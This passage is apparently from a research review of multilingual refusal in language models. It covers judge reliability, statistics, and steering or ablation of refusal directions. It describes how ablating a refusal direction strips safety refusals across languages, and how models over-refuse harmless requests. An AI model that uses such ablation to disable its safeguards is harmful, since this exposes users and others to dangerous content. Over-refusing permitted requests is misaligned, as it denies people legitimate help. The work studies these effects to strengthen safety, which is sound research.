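A simple way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Each language needs its own list, and translating the English one may not produce the phrases that a model uses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) extended an English-only phrase detector to French and German by collecting phrases from the models' own replies. Phrase lists still miss unusual refusals, and they miscount replies that apologise and then help. Wang and colleagues used an even cruder measure, the opening tokens of replies, to select directions. For Qwen in Yoruba, the only such token was "Mo", meaning "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

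A second method is to translate each reply into English and pass it to a classifier trained on English, as Wang and colleagues did with WildGuard. This works for any language that a translation system covers. However, the classifier receives only the translation, so a dropped "not" can reverse its label, and a fluent translation can hide a garbled original.

The third method is to have a multilingual model judge the original request and reply. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, instructing it to count a reply as a refusal only if it gave none of the requested content. A reply that declined but still gave some useful detail counted as an answer, as did garbled or irrelevant replies unless they clearly declined.

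Aziz and colleagues scored the same replies with two multilingual safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, to see how much the choice of judge affects the results. The table gives the harmful refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The WildGuard row comes from Wang and colleagues, who generated their replies separately.

| Judge | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 57.0% | 50.5% |
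| Qwen3Guard | 93.0% | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| WildGuard, after translation into English | 98.1% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| PolyGuard | 97.2% | 95.3% | 95.6% |

The four refusal rates are within six points of each other in English but differ by up to 45 points in Korean. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama refuses 42 points less often in Korean than in English, but with PolyGuard as the judge, the gap is under two points. Different definitions of refusal may explain part of this discrepancy, especially for replies that mix warnings with help.

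### Checking the judge

Aziz and colleagues ran a human check of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 600 replies in the six low-resource languages, half to harmful requests and half to harmless ones.

| | Readers: refusal | Readers: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: refusal | 114 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini: not a refusal | 13 | 441 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the readers on 555 replies, or 92.5%. That figure is high partly because most of the replies were not refusals. A judge that never reported a refusal would have agreed with the readers 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance agreement here would be 64.8%, so kappa is (92.5 − 64.8) / (100 − 64.8), or 0.787, which is good but not excellent. Kappa for individual languages ranged from 0.925 in Swahili to 0.630 in Burmese.

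GPT-4o-mini, the judge, overcounted refusals, with 32 false positives and 13 false negatives. The overcounting matters most where real refusals are rare. The false positives made up 6.8% of the 473 replies that readers did not consider refusals. If the error rate is similar for harmless requests, a measured false refusal rate of 6% or 7% could consist entirely of judging errors.

The readers had a machine translation of each reply, so they may have missed the same things as an automatic judge. In a harder test by Akinode and colleagues, three native speakers labelled each of 1,500 replies to harmful prompts. Agreement between the judge, GPT-4.1, and the majority of the speakers was much lower than agreement in the audit by Aziz and colleagues. It was 57% compared with 95% in Amharic, 61% compared with 91% in Yoruba, and 80% compared with 97% in Swahili. Part of the difference comes from the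 task, since Akinode and colleagues used three labels instead of two and included no easy replies to harmless requests. Newer judges agreed with the speakers only slightly more often, with overall agreement of 70% for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

Many studies do not check their judge in the languages where it is most likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did not do so in every language they studied. Eight others, including three that judged text in low-resource languages, made no such comparison.

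### Why the harmful refusal rate is not enough

A model that refuses every request has a perfect harmful refusal rate. Faruna found that clamping an English direction in Llama-3-8B raised harmful refusal in Igala by 81 points but also made the model refuse all 50 harmless requests. The model's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, fell by only 0.28 points, so capability benchmarks can miss false refusals. For Llama-3.1-70B, Faruna reported gains in harmful refusal of 96 to 100 points in four languages but did not measure false refusals, so it is unclear how much of that gain is useful.

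The same problem can arise without steering. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a selectivity of only 3.7 percentage points. In Khmer, it refused 31.1% of harmful requests but only 7.0% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 24.1 points. Yoruba would look like the safest of the six low-resource languages for Qwen if they were ranked only by how often it refused harmful requests.

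Without Yoruba, the mean false refusal rate in low-resource languages across the three models falls from about 10% to 6.5%, while the mean harmful refusal rate stays at 43.9%. A false refusal rate averaged over a few languages can therefore depend heavily on whether Yoruba is included.

Selectivity is a useful summary, but it doesn't show the two refusal rates it is calculated from. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones has the same selectivity as a model that refuses 52% and 2%, though few people would consider them equally good. Selectivity also depends on the judge. For Qwen in Burmese, it is 21.1 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With Qwen3Guard, the measured refusal rate is slightly higher on harmful requests but 18.4 points higher on harmless ones, which reduces selectivity to 5.0 points.

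The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Alpaca consists of everyday tasks that look nothing like harmful requests, and the three models in PolyRefuse refused at most 2% of them in English. Akinode and colleagues used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. The eight models they tested refused between 32% and 72% of these in English. The models differ, but such a large gap suggests that Alpaca is an easy test. A steered model could pass it and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. Neuwinger and colleagues address this by pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones and scoring both.

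### Refusing and failing to understand

Some replies neither help nor refuse because of harm. The model may say that it does not know the language, misread the request or produce nonsense. Aziz and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to count any reply that says it cannot help as a refusal, whatever the reason, so "I'm sorry, I can't help because I don't understand Yoruba" would probably count. This is a serious weakness for a steering study, because an intervention that confuses the model can produce more of these replies and appear to have restored refusal.

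Akinode and colleagues added a third label, deflected, for replies that neither explicitly refuse nor provide the requested content. The table shows how native speakers labelled 250 replies in each language, 50 from each of five models, and how often GPT-4.1's labels matched theirs.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected | Judge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
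| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

The models refused only a quarter as often in Amharic as in Swahili, yet they also gave fewer harmful answers, because most of their Amharic replies missed the point. Amharic would therefore look far less safe than Swahili if a study counted only refusals, and safer if it counted only harmful answers. Neither count would show that the models mostly failed to understand. A model that learns better Amharic may start giving harmful answers where it now misses the point.

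The same pattern appears in the wider set of models that Akinode and colleagues tested, this time with GPT-4.1 as judge. The average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Deflections accounted for most of the drop in refusals, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%.

Deflection also distorts the false refusal rate, which can be lower in a language where the model answers fewer harmless requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the harmless requests in English and only 15% in Yoruba, but in Yoruba it deflected more of them (46%, compared with 12% in English) and answered fewer (39%, compared with 47%).

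One remedy is to ask the judge separately whether the reply refused and whether it was harmful, as *Lost in Translation?* (2026) does. Replies that did neither then form their own category. Another is to read the flagged refusals, as Faruna did. With Llama-3.1-70B as the steered model, 92% of the replies flagged as refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine refusals, while most of those from the smaller models were not. Only one reader judged the replies, so we don't know how often another would have agreed.

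### How far chance can move a result

A refusal rate measured on a few dozen requests can differ considerably from the rate on all similar requests. Faruna reported that Mistral-7B, steered in Igala, refused 6% of harmless requests, which met the study's limit of 10%. That is 3 refusals in 50. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a result. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n the number of requests and z = 1.96:

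[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 50, this gives 0.091 ± 0.071, or about 2% to 16%, so the actual false refusal rate could be well above the limit. With 30 refusals in 500 requests, which is also 6%, the interval would be about 4% to 8%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.6% to 12.6% for 3 in 50, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 in 50, its interval has zero width, as if the model could never refuse a harmless request, while the Wilson interval extends to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, also does badly on small tests. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 88% of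 the time with 50 items and 69% with 15, while Wilson intervals contained it 95% to 96% of the time.

Very small tests can reveal large gaps, but they cannot rank languages. *LSR* measured refusal rates of 35% to 55% in West African languages with only 14 harmful probes. With 14 replies, a refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%, which covers all of those rates.

Selectivity is less certain than either of the rates it combines, because both contribute error. For Qwen in Yoruba, the standard error of the difference is √(0.435 × 0.565/572 + 0.398 × 0.602/500), or about 3.0 points. The 95% interval for its selectivity of 3.7 points is therefore about −2 to 10 points, so even with more than a thousand requests, the data are compatible with no selectivity.

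Testing many languages also makes false positives more likely. A study of 23 languages in three models makes 69 comparisons, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if nothing had changed. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, corrected for this when they compared prompts in which only one part was in another language. Three of their four comparisons showed differences of about 5.3 points on 190 harmful behaviours, but none remained significant after the correction.

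Confidence intervals account only for random variation in which requests were chosen, not for errors in translation or judging. Using more requests would therefore not remove the 45-point disagreement over Llama's Korean replies.

### A minimum protocol

A claim that steering has strengthened refusal in a particular language needs at least the following:

- Harmless requests in that language, preferably several hundred, with some worded like harmful ones. The study should report both refusal rates before and after steering, and count deflections separately. If the claim concerns the removal of refusal, it also has to allow for languages where the model already complied with most requests, as normalised transfer does.
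- A random direction of equal size as a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with the refusal direction, so adding it disturbs the model without pushing it towards refusal. If refusals rise just as much, the cause is the disturbance. A direction for some other concept is a poorer control. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that such directions can change how often attacks succeed, and that in most models their overlap with the refusal direction predicts the change. With clamping, the control should add the same amount to each activation, because clamping a random direction at the same level would usually add a different amount.
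- Separate requests for estimating the direction, tuning the strength and testing the result. Choosing the best of several strengths on the test requests favours lucky results. If seven settings all had a true false refusal rate of 10%, and each faced 50 new requests, the chance that at least one would show 4% or less is about 56%. All translations of a request should also stay in the same group, or the test will include requests that the researchers have already used in another language.
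- Native speakers who check a sample of the translated requests and of the replies, both with and without steering, since steering may produce kinds of reply that the judge handles badly. Akinode and colleagues paid annotators $0.20 per reply. At that rate, three readers for 200 replies would cost $120 per language.
- A 95% interval for each rate and for the change in selectivity. Since the model receives the same requests before and after steering, the analysis should compare its replies request by request, counting how many became refusals and how many stopped being refusals.

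## Testing whether a direction from one language works in another

A refusal direction estimated from one language transfers to another if it also changes refusal there. Directions from languages in which a model usually refuses work in most other languages, but those from languages in which it rarely refuses are much less reliable, and some fail even in their own language.

### The evidence for a universal direction

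Wang and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The weaker is that a direction estimated from English works in other languages, perhaps because models use English internally as an intermediate language. The stronger is that a direction from any language the model handles well would be about as effective.

"Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages" first tests a refusal direction estimated from English prompts. The harmful PolyRefuse requests were given in 14 languages to models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2). Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance in every safety-aligned language, even in models that had refused reliably in most languages. The paper then tests directions estimated from German, Chinese and Thai, which differ in family and script, by ablating each in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Compliance approached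 or exceeded 90% in all the safety-aligned languages, regardless of the source language. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

A direction can work in other languages even if the model is not perfectly aligned in the source language. Before any steering, Llama complied with 25% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean, yet directions from both languages worked in others.

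A control in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the choice of vector matters. Ablating the selected English direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2%. Ablating two other differences of means, taken from different layers or tokens, left it at 100% and 55%. The 55% result shows that even a poorly chosen vector can remove many refusals.

Not every reply that counts as compliance is harmful. Wang and colleagues show a Korean example in which the model stopped refusing but wrote a positive message instead of the harmful one requested. They describe such cases as a small fraction of the total. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, counted harmful answers instead and found much larger differences between languages. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-70B from which someone else had removed a refusal direction. It gave harmful answers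 to 81% of harmful requests in English, 89% in Polish and only 50% in German. The original model did so for at most 3.3% in each language. This is only indirect evidence about transfer between languages, because they do not state which language the direction came from. They also generated the requests separately in each language, so the lower German rate may reflect different requests.

Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse intervention, adding directions from English, German and Thai. Compliance fell to zero or nearly zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction in Gemma reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%. Ablation had a clearer effect there, raising compliance from 57% to 87% with the English direction and to over 90% with the others. Directions extracted from Yoruba worked poorly in Llama and Qwen, and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses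 more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

The addition results cover harmful requests only, so the effect on false refusals is unknown.

### What near-parallel directions explain

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions for different languages being nearly parallel. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference-in-means vectors for every other language, at each layer and template marker. Cosine similarity was consistently high around the layers where the directions worked best, near layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen and 19 to 23 in Gemma.

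Let **u** and **w** be the unit directions for the source and target languages, and let c be their cosine similarity. Adding α**u** to an activation raises its component along **w** by αc. Ablating **u** from the vector **w** leaves **w** − c**u**, whose component along **w** is 1 − c². The table gives the results for four values of c.

| Cosine similarity | Share of an addition that acts along **w** | Share of **w** left after ablating **u** |
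|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A direction from another language has nearly the same effect as the target language's own direction when their similarity is 0.9. If the similarity is lower, a larger steering strength can partly compensate when the direction is added, but not when it is ablated, because ablation has no strength to adjust. The larger strength also moves the activation further in irrelevant ways.

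The calculation assumes that refusal in the target language has the direction **w**, the difference of means measured in that language. This assumption is reasonable for German or Thai, where the model refuses most harmful requests, but doubtful for a language in which the model answers nearly all of them, because the difference then reflects little refusal.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original test, so it was hard to know whether its results were typical. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. On a widely used 0-to-5 scale of language resources, English scores 5, Polish 4, Thai and Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1.

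Before steering, the model complied with about a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian and around nine in ten in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova estimated a direction from each of these three languages and from English, then ablated each direction in all four languages. The table gives the compliance rates on harmful requests.

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
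|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Ablating the English or Belarusian direction left compliance at about 90% or more in every language tested. But the right-hand columns are misleading without the compliance rates before ablation. In Tajik, for example, compliance was 92.0% both before and after ablating the Tajik direction, so the ablation did not raise it.

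Normalised transfer corrects for this by dividing the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

normalised transfer = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means ablation eliminated refusal, and 0 means it changed nothing. For the English direction in Belarusian, compliance rose from about 0.24 to 0.99, which gives (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76, or about 0.99. The next table gives all 16 values, using Ivanova's figures where the paper states them and calculating the rest from the compliance rates above. Those rates are less rounded than the ones in this example, so the table shows 1.00 for English to Belarusian.

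| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In terms of refusals, normalised transfer equals 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate after ablation to the rate before it. Bashkir's value on itself is −1.30 because removing its supposed refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 12.1% to 27.8%, or 2.3 times its starting value, and 1 − 2.3 = −1.3.

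Normalised transfer is unstable when its denominator, the number of points by which compliance could still rise, is small. In English, where 95 points were left, a change of one percentage point in the final rate moves normalised transfer by about 0.01. The same change moves it by 0.08 in Bashkir, where 12 points were left, and by 0.125 in Tajik, where 8 were left. A few unusual replies or judging errors can therefore look like a substantial effect. The scale is also asymmetric, with a maximum of 1 but a minimum that could in principle reach −7.3 in Bashkir.

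Normalisation can magnify both noise and real effects, and Ivanova's confidence intervals help tell them apart. After the Bashkir direction was ablated, compliance in Bashkir had a 95% interval of 68.4% to 76.1%. With the starting rate held at 87.9%, that puts normalised transfer between about −1.6 and −1.0. The fall of nearly 16 points is therefore too large to be sampling noise, although the normalised score of −1.30 exaggerates it. Ablation may have disrupted the model's Bashkir, leading the judge to count some confused replies as refusals. The same calculation gives −0.26 to 0.26 for the Tajik direction in Tajik and −0.08 to 0.35 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, so both are compatible with no effect. All these ranges would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the starting rates.

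Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any of the languages tested, but the results in the table are more mixed. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible rise, and produced 30% of the possible rise in English. The Tajik direction works poorly compared with the English and Belarusian directions, but it must contain something related to refusal. The evidence for the Bashkir direction is weaker, since ablating it produced 25% of the possible rise in Belarusian and almost none in English.

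The effect of adding the English direction also varied by language in Ivanova's tests. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Tajik had the largest fall in percentage points, but relative to its starting level, compliance fell by 96% in Belarusian and by 53% in both Bashkir and Tajik, close to the 52% for Yoruba in Gemma. Stronger steering might have reduced compliance further, since Aziz and colleagues found that lower-resource languages needed more of the direction to reach their peak refusal rate. Ivanova's figures, like those of Wang and colleagues, don't include harmless requests.

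Faruna also found that an English direction raised refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, but not in Arabic. English is therefore a useful source of directions for several languages that would be poor sources themselves.

### Why some languages make poor sources

Across these studies, directions generally worked better when they came from languages in which the model refused more often. Source languages with compliance rates up to about 29% worked well, including Belarusian in Qwen2.5-14B and Korean in Llama. Yoruba in Gemma, at 57%, gave intermediate results, and languages at 74% or above worked badly. These results come from different models and only a few languages, so they cannot establish a threshold. The pattern also has at least three possible explanations.

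One possible explanation is that the model has no usable refusal signal in Bashkir or Tajik. The English results rule out a complete absence. Ablating the English direction removed 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik, so most of the refusals that did occur depended on a component that English refusals also use. But this signal can still be rare in the activations researchers use to estimate the direction. The difference of means would then mostly reflect topic, wording or perhaps harmfulness.

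Another explanation is that there were too few refused requests to estimate a direction from. Like Wang and colleagues, Ivanova kept only the harmful requests that the model was likely to refuse. If the training pool contained 260 harmful requests, refusal rates of 12.1% and 8.0% would leave about 31 in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. A validation pool of 39 would shrink to about five and three. These estimates are rough because the filter uses the probabilities of opening tokens rather than the judge's verdicts. Still, choosing among many layers and markers with three to five requests would be close to guesswork.

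Aziz and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. When they estimated a direction in a low-resource language from a few labelled examples, it usually classified harmful and harmless requests less accurately than the direction from high-resource languages. Its accuracy improved with more examples. However, they tested classification rather than steering, and small samples can sometimes be enough, since Joad and colleagues obtained effective directions from 32 English requests of each type.

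Poor translation is a third possible explanation. Wang and colleagues' back-translation score was lowest for Yoruba, and Ivanova was least confident in checking Bashkir. If translation garbles the harmful requests, their average activation may differ from that of the harmless requests for reasons unrelated to harm.

Even with corrected translations, the direction computed in another language can be nearly orthogonal to the English one. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful requests and wrote a second version adapted to local culture. At layer 16 of a Mistral, a Llama and a Qwen2.5 model, the cosine similarity between the English direction and the difference of means for the corrected translations was between −0.15 and 0.14 in 11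 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results.

Even the Swahili direction, the exception, is far from parallel to the English one. Their cosine similarity is 0.46, so ablating the English direction would leave 79% of the Swahili direction's squared length. The Swahili difference was also only about 59% as long as the English difference, so its component along the English direction was about 27% of the English value (0.46 × 0.59).

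This makes bad translation a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't establish that the English direction would fail in these languages. Oppong and colleagues measured geometry without steering the models, and they note that splitting words into many small tokens, especially in Amharic, may distort the activations. Their reported similarities also come from the same layer in every model, and measuring at one layer can miss a closer match at another. In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir direction had a similarity of about −0.01 with the English one at layer 30, where the English direction worked best, but was closest to English at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was closest at layers 20 to 25.

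The Bashkir results also show that low similarity between two languages' directions is a poor guide to whether one language will respond to the other's direction. At layer 30, the Bashkir difference of means was nearly perpendicular to the English direction. Yet ablating the English direction removed most refusals in Bashkir, and adding it stopped about half of the harmful compliance. The Bashkir difference is probably a bad estimate of what controls refusal, even in Bashkir. The low similarity would then reflect a problem with using Bashkir as a source of directions more than with steering it as a target.

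Having so few refusals seems the best overall explanation for why the Bashkir and Tajik directions failed, because it both weakens the signal and shrinks the sample. Researchers could separate these effects by estimating an English direction from only 20 or 30 refused requests and using three to five more to select its layer. If that direction still worked in other languages, sample size alone could not explain the Bashkir and Tajik results.

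### A diffusion language model

The models discussed so far write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with a reply of blank positions and fills them in over a series of steps, using the whole text at each step. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether refusal directions transfer between English and Chinese in one such model, LLaDA-8B, which was trained mainly on English, Chinese and code.

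The directions were estimated by difference of means and ablated at every layer, token and filling-in step. The test set had 100 harmful requests. Refusals were counted by searching the replies for refusal phrases, and Llama Guard 2 classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

| Source and target | Refusals before | Refusals after | Judged safe before | Judged safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 97% | 1% | 99% | 31% |
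| Chinese to English | 86% | 3% | 100% | 9% |

Transfer was strong both ways. The starting rates in the first row match those the study gives elsewhere for English requests, so the two pairs of baselines may have been swapped, but the changes are too large for this to affect the conclusion. The published list of refusal phrases is in English, so the safety judgements are better evidence than phrase matching for the Chinese replies.

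In LLaDA, the diffusion model, researchers could find the direction in the template markers before a request. LLaDA processes all positions together, so these markers can contain information about the request, which is impossible in a model that reads from left to right. A direction taken from them reduced refusals in English from 97% to 4%. Steering had the most effect during the first filling-in steps.

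Shnaidman and colleagues then applied the direction from LLaDA, a diffusion model, to Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model, and found no change in refusal or safety. They take this as evidence that refusal directions depend on the architecture. But there is generally no reason for the same coordinates to have the same meaning in two separately trained models, even if their architectures are identical. The result shows that a direction cannot simply be copied from one model to another, but it is little evidence that diffusion in particular caused the failure.

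### Evidence from newer models

Most of these transfer tests used models released in 2024. The closest test in a newer model is in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, where Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They used pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests to estimate separate harmfulness directions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the directions for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. This is much closer to the near-parallel directions Wang and colleagues found than to the results for Bashkir or Amharic.

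Kompella and Mahajan also tested whether the directions affected refusal. They took requests in the Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 each time it generated a token. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests (95% interval: 50% to 78%) and 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. A direction estimated from the difference between refused and answered requests, at the point where the model gives its verdict, produced at most one refusal in five attempts.

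Unlike the addition tests in older models, this one includes both harmless requests and a random control. However, Kompella and Mahajan estimated the directions separately for each language, so the experiment gives evidence that the directions are similar and that they affect refusal, but does not directly show that the English direction would work in Tamil. A similarity of 0.90 makes that likely, but testing it would require applying the English direction to Tamil requests. Kompella and Mahajan checked other parts of their account in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which does not reason before answering in their setup, but did not repeat this steering test there.

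## Finding out why a model fails to refuse in a given language

Adding an English direction can make a model refuse in languages where it rarely refuses on its own, so at least part of the mechanism that produces refusals must still work in those languages. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. The model may not represent a request in Yoruba or Amharic as harmful, which Aziz and colleagues call a representation failure. Or it may represent the request as harmful but answer anyway, which they call an action failure. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers examine the activations to tell them apart.

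### Two diagnoses and their repairs

A representation failure calls for training on more text in the language, more examples of harmful and harmless requests, or both, because the model has no internal distinction between the two kinds of request that steering could strengthen. An action failure is easier to repair because the distinction already exists. A developer can use a few dozen examples in the language to raise the scores of harmful requests or to lower the score at which the system treats a request as harmful. Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a repair.

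Steering can help show whether a model fails to refuse because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it does but the harmful ones score too low to trigger refusal. Suppose a model refuses once a request's score along a direction reaches 5. If harmful and harmless requests both score 2, adding 3 makes it refuse both. If harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones 1, adding 1 to every request makes it refuse only the harmful ones. When the same addition produces refusals mainly on harmful requests, the model must already have distinguished them in some way.

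Sometimes a model fails to refuse because it does not understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to summarise in English the aims of harmful requests. Four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, identified 99.2% of the aims when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when they were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Larger open models and closed models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in the same four languages.

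In a related test, the small models could fetch a web page containing harmful material before answering. They gave harmful answers less often when they had not understood the request. On requests they had understood, the rate was similar in the four languages (71.0%) and in English (67.9%). On requests they had not understood, it was lower in the four languages (53.7%) than in English (63.8%). Some missing refusals in these languages therefore occur because the model does not understand the request. Steering with a harm direction is unlikely to fix those cases, though it may well make the model decline more often.

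### Evidence that the harm signal is weak

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between languages partly to weak separation of harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. If an activation's average distance is *a* to the rest of its own group and *b* to the other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. For example, an activation with average distances of 3 to its own group and 4 to the other scores 0.25. The average over all requests can range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, better separated groups.

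| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts, but Yoruba doesn't fit the explanation. In Llama, Yoruba scores well above German, yet Llama answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal occurs in Qwen. Gemma is the only model in which the least protected language also has the lowest score.

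Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. Compactness raises the silhouette score because it makes *a* smaller. Distances also reflect differences between activations that have nothing to do with refusal, so damaged translations that resemble one another could raise the score too. The silhouette score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model is protected in a language. The position of the failures among the activations is more informative. In two-dimensional plots, the harmful requests that a model answered fell between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused. This looks more like a signal that is too weak than like missing information.

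Oppong and colleagues found a much more drastic loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, extends an English collection of requests that a model should not answer, called Do-Not-Answer. Each request has a corrected literal translation and a localised version. For each language, the researchers calculated how much of the English difference of means **d** reappeared in the target language's difference of means **t**:

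retained component = (**t** · **d**) / (**d** · **d**) × 100%

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts differ from safe ones along the English direction as much as they do in English. At 0%, the two groups have the same average score along that direction, and below 0%, harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones. The table gives the values at layer 16, with the literal version first and the localised version second.

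| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%, and half of the values are negative. Localisation made little difference, which suggests that unfamiliar cultural references are not the main problem.

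These numbers would fit a representation failure, but Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts without routing them to refusal. They call their evidence correlational. One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell the two failures apart. Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request, and according to the main text it clearly understood the language and the intent. According to the note beside the example, however, it failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the localised one.

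### Evidence that the model registers harm and answers anyway

Aziz and colleagues tested the diagnoses more directly. They took the direction estimated from ten high-resource languages and scored harmful and harmless requests in other languages along it. They measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of request using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 if the scores carry no information and 1 if every harmful request outscores every harmless one.

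In most languages, the AUC was above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Several model-language pairs had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. An invented example shows how this can happen, again with a model that refuses at a score of 5.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
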